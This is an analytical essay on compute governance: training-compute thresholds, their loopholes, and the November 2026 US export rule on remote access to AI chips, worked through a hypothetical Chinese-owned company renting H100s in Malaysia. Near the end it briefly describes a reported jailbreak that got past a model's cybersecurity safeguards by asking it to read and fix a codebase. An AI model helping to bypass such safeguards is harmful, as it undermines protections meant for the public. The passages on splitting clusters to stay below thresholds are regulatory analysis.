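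The order also required companies to report any large cluster they possessed, whatever they used it for. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center. The Singapore company's cluster reaches 2% of that with 8-bit values. The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, about 67 times lower than the 2023 threshold. The 2023 order was meant to collect information about the largest clusters, whereas the new rule is meant to keep certain foreign customers away from much smaller ones.

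The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a smaller model or change the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26.

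In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he doubted that models should be regulated by cost and computation instead of by their actual risks. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which he signed a year later, still uses the 10^26 threshold, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores) toward the total. Its heaviest duties also depend on a company's revenue.

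*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California still has to settle which companies SB 53 should cover as it implements the law, and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California may also come to rely less on the compute threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, and for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Counting operations is of little help with such a cap because the cap concerns who or what does the research.

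### The argument for controlling compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for restricting compute. Its premise is that the most capable models need very large amounts of compute. Developers also need data and algorithms, but people can copy these, like trained models, almost for free. Compute, by contrast, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. A government that controls compute can therefore see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to do so, and enforce its rules.

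The four properties show that controlling compute is feasible, but whether it is useful depends on the opening claim about capable models. Three of the properties belong to hardware, which can be seized, and not to a count of operations. A training threshold such as 10^26 operations is quantifiable but lacks the other three properties, so enforcing it depends on honest developers or on someone monitoring the hardware.

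Training a leading model is detectable because it takes many thousands of chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Smaller clusters are much harder to detect. A thousand H100s with their cooling draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, a little more than a thousand American homes use, and could sit unnoticed in a corner of an ordinary data center.

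Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, as Google did with the largest of its first Gemini models in 2023. If the Singapore company put 500 chips in each of two buildings, each building would have 7.9 million TPP, which is below the capacity limit unless the regulator counts them together. Splitting the run doesn't avoid a training threshold, because the total number of operations stays the same. It also requires fast connections between the sites and doesn't hide the purchase of the chips, so it weakens this premise but doesn't refute it.

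Compute is excludable because a chip can be in only one place and its owner can refuse to let others use it. For the hardware itself, this is probably the most secure premise. But someone without the hardware may still obtain what it produced. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related ways of reusing a model can save up to about 90% of the training compute. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips for a run of 10^25 operations might therefore get a similar model from 10^24, if it has access to a suitable teacher model.

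Chip scores are easy to calculate, but training compute is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for measuring it. They considered the details unimportant because the amount used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for models far from a threshold, but a company near one has an incentive to choose the method that gives the lower number.

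At 8 bits, the Singapore company's chips could perform twice as many operations in the same 90 days, or 6.2 × 10^24. The cluster's TPP would not change, because TPP corrects for bit length, but 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally toward the EU and California thresholds.

This also limits what the data center's Australian owner can verify. The owner knows that the company used 2.16 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed 7.7 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit values in that time, which is below the EU's threshold, or 1.5 × 10^25 on 8-bit values, which is above it. The owner would therefore need to know something about the customer's software to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

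Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, including many of the newest leading models. A regulator can demand the figure from the developer, but it has little public information to check it against.

A few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A government with influence over those companies can restrict new chips quite effectively, but it has much less influence over chips already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world had computing capacity equal to about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than 4 million of that. The Singapore company needs one part in 16,000 of the world total. Export controls also give the restricted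 country a reason to build its own supply chain, a risk that Sastry and colleagues list among the approach's limits.

### Counting loopholes

A training threshold also needs a rule about which operations to count. Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of training compute, and its preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data toward that total.

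Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, the long initial run on large amounts of data. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Counting it would also require downstream companies to keep recalculating the total as they modified a model. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, because they found that it produced a statistically significant improvement in performance, of about 2%, once it used 14.4%. The choice made little difference in 2024, but it matters more now that developers get so much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

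Another technique is model expansion, in which a developer adds weights to a trained model and continues training the larger version. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. With a 76% saving, a model that would normally take 2 × 10^26 operations would take 4.8 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators adjust the count for such savings. This would close the loophole, but counting operations is appealing largely because it leaves little to dispute, and the adjustment would turn the count into an estimate that a company could challenge.

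### Compute spent when a model runs

Running a trained model is called inference. A developer can improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer or by selecting the best of many attempts at a problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference usually improves performance as much as using about 100 times more compute for training. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform roughly as well as one trained with 10^26.

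Operations performed during inference do not count toward a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them addresses inference.

This loophole is expensive to use at scale. A company with millions of customers can't easily spend 1,000 times as much on every question, but a military laboratory that needs only a few very good answers can. Military uses are among the main reasons for restricting compute.

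Limits on chips and clusters work better here because they apply to hardware whatever it runs. The memory bandwidth limit in the January 2026 rule on sales to China targets the property that matters most for inference. But a limit on total processing performance (TPP) can't account for better software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. As the same chips support more use, a fixed hardware limit gradually allows more than regulators intended.

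### Algorithmic progress

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe progress in two steps. Money buys operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

f_h is the number of operations a given sum of money buys, and f_a is the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

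The improvements have an access effect, in that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. They also have a performance effect, in that the biggest spenders get better performance for the same money and usually reach new capabilities first. How a threshold should change therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the few leading models should probably rise as developers spend more. One meant to track everyone who can build a model with a given dangerous ability has to fall, so a regulator with both aims needs more than one threshold.

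How fast a limit on training compute would have to fall is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. It argues that the two estimates for training are misleading and that the third is about the cost of running models. If the figures are nonetheless roughly right for training, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.1 × 10^24, the amount the Singapore company used, after five halvings, or 30 to 40 months.

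Restricting compute may slow research into better algorithms, but it can't easily stop it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that developing the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in 28 hours.

### Has 10^26 become too high?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

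In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). But many later models were far more capable and still stayed below that threshold.

Other developers have gone well past the threshold. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The threshold therefore still covers some leading models, but whether it covers a particular one depends partly on how efficiently the developer trains, which is an odd basis for safety duties.

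SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model using more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's largest models could therefore subject it to the law's general duties. But a developer must publish a transparency report only before releasing a new frontier model, so a Claude model below the threshold would not require one. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more Claude models, although *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations.

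The thread's author, backslashN, considers the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal would let researchers publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the proposal allows for, inspectors have to watch many more clusters. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" may not include Anthropic's strongest models, which may have used several times 10^26, and that the outcome depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. The objection is reasonable, but if that requirement keeps falling, the problem is only delayed.

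Training compute thresholds rely on a series of correlations that Heim and Koessler describe. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. New data raise doubts about the first two correlations.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample from the company's own codebase. Since February 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of this, but if better methods explain much of it, training with 10^26 operations now produces a lower loss than it did in 2025.

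Loss is also only loosely related to capability. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and ran the capability tests with different settings, so comparisons between companies are rough. Within each company, the differences probably come mostly from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. A compute threshold that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

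Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more of the efficient models, but also the largest version of Llama 3.1, which was released in July 2024 and is far behind the frontier at the end of 2026. That model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a Claude model from 2026 could have used about the same amount. A compute threshold cannot separate two models with the same training compute, however different their abilities.

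Heim and Koessler recommended using a compute threshold only as an initial filter, with evaluations of each model determining which safety measures its developer must take. That still seems sensible, because regulators need some way to choose which models to test. But the threshold has to be low enough that it rarely misses a dangerous model, and lowering it means regulators have to examine more harmless ones.

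## Restricting the rental of computing power

The Singapore company sends its data and software over a network to 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and downloads the finished weights 90 days later. It never receives the chips, which still belong to the data center's Australian owner, so a rule against selling chips to Chinese companies doesn't obviously apply.

Whether a restriction on selling chips should also cover renting them depends on its purpose. A rented H100 can train the same models as a purchased one, so for a government that wants to keep Chinese companies from training powerful models, renting is as bad as selling for as long as the contract lasts. But a company that rents chips can't move them to a military site or take them apart, and it loses access to them if the owner closes its account. A government that worries mainly about hardware reaching China, or that wants to be able to cut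 off Chinese developers in a crisis, could reasonably prefer renting to selling.

American law has long treated the two acts differently, but for a more technical reason.

### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and technology, and BIS decided early on that computing time is none of these. It did so in advisory opinions, its written answers to companies that ask how the regulations apply to them.

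In the first opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered a company that asked about letting customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines. BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity is a service that the regulations don't cover. DeButts (2014) notes that this holds only if the provider doesn't export controlled software or technology, such as a controlled program that the customer has to install. The customer can still be an exporter. If a manufacturer in Ohio stores controlled turbine designs on a rented server in Ireland, the manufacturer, not the server's owner, has exported them.

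The 2011 opinion dealt with the provider's own staff. A foreign administrator who maintains a server in Texas may be able to open a customer's controlled files, which looks like a deemed export. BIS decided the provider needed no license for such employees, because the provider was not the exporter of the data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found BIS's reasoning about who the exporter is "a bit at odds" with normal export concepts. That criticism seems fair, since an administrator who reads the turbine designs learns the same things whoever the exporter is.

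In its last opinion on the subject, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) considered online stores whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. BIS applied the reasoning from 2009 and concluded that offering programs this way was not an export either.

The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) complained that the first two opinions covered few situations and put the burden of compliance on cloud users instead of providers. The opinions from 2009 weren't written with clusters for training language models in mind, but BIS's reasoning didn't depend on the amount of computing, so it applied equally to 1,000 H100s. The Australian owner could have rented all 1,000 to a company from Shenzhen without a license, but would have needed one to send a single H100 there.

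### How much computing power is involved

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 H100 chips. IAPS calculates that this would increase the total advanced AI computing power available to China by about 60%, which implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources.

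The estimate is second-hand, and IAPS says its calculation depends on the reports being right. Even half that amount would be important, because the full figure is 670 times the Singapore company's cluster and about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The advisory opinions left it unclear whether BIS could restrict rentals without a new law. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the law that gives BIS its powers. Lawler argued that China could use the cloud as "a real tool to sidestep" controls on physical exports (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026.

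Neither the House bill (H.R. 2683) nor the Senate bill (S. 3519) would by itself ban any rental. Each would allow BIS to write rules about remote access, and the bill's definitions would limit what BIS could later restrict. Those limits differ greatly between the two bills.

The House bill defines remote access broadly, and as IAPS reads it, the definition appears to include SaaS. The Senate bill covers only IaaS, and only when the customer is a "foreign person of concern". The term covers the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, an entity located or headquartered in one of those countries, or a person subject to that country's jurisdiction. The Senate bill also names Hong Kong and Macau.

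IAPS compares the possible scopes on a grid. One axis is the kind of cloud service, and the other is the kind of item the customer reaches through it: only advanced AI chips, anything on the control list, or anything subject to the regulations. The last category includes a huge number of ordinary products that BIS doesn't list individually and groups together as EAR99. The examples in this version of the grid are illustrative, and each row adds to the one above it.

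| Items controlled | Rented machines (IaaS) | Managed platform (PaaS) | Finished software (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips only | Renting H100s to train a model | Sending data to a training service that runs on H100s | Using a chatbot that runs on H100s |
| Anything on the control list | Renting other listed computers | Building a program with listed software tools | Designing circuits in a browser with listed software |
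| Anything subject to the regulations | Renting ordinary servers | Building a shop's website on a standard platform | Using an online spreadsheet |

The Senate bill covers anything on the control list, but only when it is used through rented machines. IAPS considers this too narrow, because a company can also train a model on a managed platform. If the Singapore company stopped renting machines and uploaded its data and training program to a service that ran the job for it, the same 1,000 chips could do the same work, but the Senate bill would give BIS no authority over the arrangement.

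IAPS therefore recommends adding PaaS, including managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model". The word "operate" would extend BIS's authority well beyond training. For example, a Chinese bank would presumably be operating a model if it uploaded an open-weight model to a managed service and used it to answer customers' questions.

The argument against extending the restrictions to SaaS is that the executive branch would gain power over ordinary software. IAPS shares this concern but does not think Congress has to exclude SaaS. Including it would give BIS clear authority over access to American models, and Congress could limit that authority in the same law.

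The Senate bill's definition of the customer may leave a bigger gap than its definition of the service. The Singapore company's parent is headquartered in China, but the company itself is neither located nor headquartered there, and the definition that IAPS describes doesn't mention parent companies. Unless a court decided that a foreign subsidiary is "subject to the jurisdiction" of China, the Singapore company could keep renting machines, and any Chinese company could set up a similar subsidiary.

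The act had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Tang reported that it had passed the House and that senators were pursuing several other bills on chip exports. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate acts first.

### What the November 2026 rule licenses

BIS issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public has until January 19 to comment. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

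The main provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. It requires a license only when all of these conditions hold:

- The item is an advanced chip, a server containing such chips, or related software or technology.
- Someone exports the item, reexports it, or transfers it within a foreign country.
- That person has "knowledge" that the item is for a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power.
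- The computing power goes to or for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

BIS licenses the movement of chips and uses the data center's rental business as a reason to require the license, so the Chinese customer never has to apply. BIS can keep most of its 2009 position because it still treats computing time as a service, but it can refuse chips to companies that sell the service to customers it wants to exclude. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it.

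Section 744.24 is about the nationality of a data center's customers, and the data center can be in Malaysia, Norway or Kenya. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes the rule as restricting chips for data centers in countries under a US arms embargo. Shipments of these chips to those countries already needed a license.

In the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip maker that sells 1,000 H100s to the Australian owner doesn't need a license under this section if it has no sign of who will rent them. It does need one if it has read a loan application in which the owner names a Chinese technology group as its main tenant. BIS also expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including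 who indirectly owns them, so an exporter that never asks about customers is taking a risk.

### Counting to 12 million

The limit lets a data center provide 757 H100s, or 333 of Nvidia's faster B200s, to the customers in question without a license.

TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't affect whether it exceeds the limit. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day is far over the limit. If it rents 700 for a year, it is under the limit and gets more than 25 times as much computing. Running at 40% of peak speed with 16-bit values, those 700 chips would perform about 8.7 × 10^24 operations in the year, nearly three times what the Singapore company used to train its model.

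This loophole is of limited use for frontier training, because at the same rate the 700 chips would need more than 11 years to reach 10^26 operations. A company that wants to compete with the leading developers can't wait that long, so it would have to rent a bigger cluster or combine several smaller ones.

The rule also adds up access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So the company could not avoid the limit by splitting its 1,000 chips between two linked data centers.

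The provision works less well if the customer does the linking. Suppose the Singapore company rents 500 chips from the Australian owner and 500 from an unrelated Japanese one, and uses its own software to coordinate a training run across both. The owners haven't networked their data centers and may not know about each other. It is unclear whether the two sites would count as linked under the rule.

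Splitting up the chips is even easier when a company only wants to run a trained model. Chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but a company can install separate copies of a finished model in separate buildings and send each user to any of them. About 885 unlinked data centers with 757 H100s each could supply all 670,000 in the estimate that IAPS cites. Nobody is likely to organize that, but a Chinese company could well use ten or twenty sites. BIS says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models, but the threshold does much more to prevent training than running.

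BIS's explanation is also unclear about whether different customers' computing power is added together. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to access for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms rent 400 H100s each in the same building, each is well below the limit, but their total is 12.7 million TPP. Adding them up would be strange if BIS is worried about one developer training a powerful model, but would make more sense if it wants to limit the total computing power that China rents.

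### Who the computing power is for

The license requirement covers direct and indirect access "to or for" a company. "To" covers the Singapore company when it rents the chips in its own name. "For" should cover intermediaries, which a Chinese company could otherwise use to avoid the rule. Examples are a Malaysian reseller that rents the chips and passes the access on to the Singapore company, or a British consulting firm that trains a model on the company's behalf and delivers only the weights.

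But it isn't obvious how far "for" extends. If the British firm trains a translation model on its own initiative and later sells it to ten customers, one of them Chinese, it probably didn't train the model for the Chinese customer. The answer is less clear if that customer paid 80% of the cost in advance. The data center's owner may have no way of learning about such a contract, but it needs a license only if it has knowledge.

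Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, shows why BIS cares about intermediaries. Tang reports that it supplies computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Sending the chips to China without a license was already illegal, while renting them to Chinese companies was generally thought to be allowed.

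### Later changes and the 90-day deadline

Section 744.24 also covers changes made after the original shipment. Otherwise, a data center could avoid the rule by opening with local customers and bringing in Chinese ones a month later. Before the Australian owner begins to provide more than 12 million TPP to the Singapore company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change must get a license. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase.

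Here BIS comes close to licensing the rental itself. The chips stay in place, and the only change is that a different customer logs in. BIS can do this because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. The solution is neat but hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, which held that renting out a machine transferred nothing.

Putting the chips into foreign-made equipment doesn't exempt them either. US export rules often exempt American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so an H100 is still covered inside a server that a Taiwanese company built.

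Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, ending February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that keep serving them without one "face future export restrictions". This penalty is odd because continuing a regulated transfer without a license would normally itself be a violation. The likely explanation is that BIS has no transfer to regulate when the chips arrived long ago and the customer hasn't changed. But it can refuse the operator's next shipment of chips, which may be enough to deter a company that has to replace them every few years.

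The conditions for selling chips such as the H200 to China also cover renting. Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the company that receives the chips must screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorized parties.

### A cluster that does two jobs

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is simple to apply if a Chinese shopping site rents 5,000 chips and uses all of them to recommend products. It is harder to apply to large internet companies that also train language models, because they can use the same chips for both.

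Suppose the Singapore company runs a recommender on its 1,000 H100s during the day and trains a language model on them for eight hours each night. The exemption is for a kind of use, so the most natural reading is that the cluster is exempt during the day and needs a license at night. Training averages only 5.3 million TPP over 24 hours, but this shouldn't matter because the threshold applies to speed, not total computation. The company would finish its original training run in 270 nights.

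If the company instead gives 600 chips to the recommender and 400 to the language model around the clock, the part that isn't exempt has a score of 6.3 million TPP. On the same reading, the data center needs no license. It would need one if the company moved another 358 chips to the language model, which might take a single command.

The data center's owner has to notice that change, and it often can't see what its customers are running. Some recommenders now use the same Transformer architecture as language models, so the pattern of activity on the chips may not show which of the two is running. The owner can write the permitted use into the contract and ask for records. That would help to show that it didn't know about a violation, but it wouldn't stop a customer who lies.

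### The requirement for five countries

The rule's other new license requirement covers exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This requirement applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Australian owner needs a license for new chips in Malaysia even if it rents them only to Malaysian hospitals. An American owner of a data center in Malaysia doesn't need one, provided the exporter files the monthly reports mentioned in The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). But if the American owner rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, section 744.24 also applies to it.

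Morrison Foerster notes that the country requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. If every new rental customer counted as a change of user, the Australian owner would need a license to rent out even 50 chips in Malaysia, because BIS's summary of the requirement mentions no capacity threshold. BIS probably doesn't intend this, since it would make the 12 million figure almost irrelevant there, but the question would still be worth raising in the comment period.

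### The Singapore company at 1,000 and at 700 chips

With 1,000 H100s, the Singapore company is over the limit, assuming the 60% stake makes the Shenzhen company its ultimate parent. The Australian owner's obligations depend on timing.

If the training run began on November 18, 2026, the owner was already serving the company when the rule took effect and has until February 17 to get a license. The run would end on February 16, the day before that deadline. If the run begins in December on chips that the owner has been renting to someone else, the change of use needs a license before the run starts. If the owner has to order new chips, the exporter needs a license to send them to Malaysia regardless of who the customer is. If the exporter knows who the customer will be, that is a second reason it needs a license.

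With 700 H100s, the company gets 11.1 million TPP. Chips already in Malaysia then need no license under section 744.24, and the company can train the same model in 129 days instead of 90. The rule therefore delays a model of this size by less than six weeks. It would be a far greater obstacle to a company that wanted 50,000 chips.

### Data centers inside the United States

If the 1,000 chips were in Arizona, the Singapore company could rent all of them without anyone needing a license under this rule. The license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Trucking H100s from California to Arizona is none of these, and neither is giving a new customer access to chips already in Arizona. In explaining the rule, BIS does refer in one place to data centers "wherever located", which might suggest that American ones are included, but in another it refers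 to "overseas data centers".

This is a serious gap given BIS's broadest aim, because a model trained in Arizona is just as useful for military and intelligence work as one trained in Malaysia. The narrower aim in BIS's press release is to stop companies from getting around chip controls through third countries, and by that standard there is no gap. One can also argue that American data centers are less risky, because investigators can get a court order for their records and the government could close an account quickly, though these advantages help only if somebody is monitoring what the customer does.

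The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over this case because it covers access to a chip even if the chip never crosses a border. The November rule therefore hasn't made the bill redundant. But the Senate version would have to mention parent companies for BIS to be confident that its authority covered the Singapore company. The two measures also cover different countries. The rule applies to Cuban customers because Cuba is in Country Group D:5, but Cuba isn't on the Senate bill's list.

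### Objections, and the dispute about past deployments

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, its chair, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step in closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". But *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the rule may threaten data center projects in Malaysia that depend on Chinese customers, and that data centers and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment there in the first nine months of 2026.

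Some objections are about the process. BIS issued 132 pages of rules without first asking for comments. Johnson notes that it cited its powers under the 2018 export control law to do so. Advance notice would have let Chinese companies rush to sign contracts, which is a fair reason for haste. But Morrison Foerster says that parts of the rule were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries. It suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could do this to make compliance easier, or to keep each site below 12 million TPP.

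The rule also reverses the division of work that Nixon Peabody complained about in 2011. Operators could previously leave export compliance largely to their customers, but now they have to investigate who owns those customers and how much computing each one uses. They are better placed to do this than a chip maker, though verifying a chain of ownership in Shenzhen is harder for them than counting chips.

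The most consequential legal objection is to BIS's assertions about earlier data center deployments for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of these assertions "significant but contestable". If those deployments already needed licenses, companies that supplied the chips could face penalties for deals they believed were legal.

Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license for advanced chips "for an entity that is headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, even when the chips go elsewhere. BIS's example was a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad. This control would clearly have applied if the Shenzhen company had bought H100s for its own data center in Malaysia. It is less clear whether it covers the Australian owner that bought H100s to rent to a Chinese-owned company. One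 could argue that those chips were "for" the Chinese-owned company, since it would use them.

The argument on the other side seems stronger. The owner received the chips and kept them, and BIS had been telling the industry since 2009 that renting out computing capacity wasn't covered. Wiley reads the US export controls in force before November 2026 as not barring data centers from providing this kind of remote access. BIS itself calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, which suggests that the existing ones didn't already cover it.

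BIS had also added to the uncertainty by abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the 2023 license requirement for the fastest chips into a different section of the regulations. Some companies wondered whether the older requirement had gone too, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). On May 31, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied.

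That guidance doesn't mention renting. It says that bona fide data center operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the regulations don't have to stop using their chips "until further notice from BIS", and it tells companies where to find the procedure for reporting their own violations. An operator with Chinese customers could have read the statement about chip use as permission to continue, but hardly as a promise that BIS would never question how the chips reached its data center.

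## Restricting access to a model that stays on its developer's servers

The Singapore company's staff also use an American developer's closed model. They send it questions and code over the internet, and it returns answers. The company rents no chips for this, and the weights never leave the developer's data center. American export lawyers had long assumed that a developer needed no license to offer such a service. In June 2026 the Commerce Department apparently decided otherwise for two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours.

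### Four kinds of access

Someone who holds a model's weights can run, alter or copy the model without the developer knowing. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a service has much less control. The customer uploads examples, such as 5,000 old support emails with good replies, and the developer trains a customized copy of the model on them. This training changes the copy's weights, but the customer never receives them, and the developer can reject the examples or delete the copy.

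Someone who only prompts the model gets text, images or code back. Someone who uses a product built on the model may not know that the product uses it. For example, a Dutch accountant's bookkeeping program might send each invoice to an American model and display the result. The model's developer then knows the software company's account but not the accountant.

Of the four kinds of access, only a transfer of weights moves the model itself. In the other three, the model stays on the developer's servers and its outputs cross the border. A restriction on exporting "the model" could therefore cover only transfers of weights or all four kinds of access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* took the cautious view and advised companies to look for every internal tool, automated agent and coding program that might pass a foreign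 employee's request to a restricted model.

### The letter of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was available to the public, with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity work. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a limited group of customers.

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement expressly covered deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

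This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to privately notify a single company of a new license requirement. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

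The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated it, that it could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, in which the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

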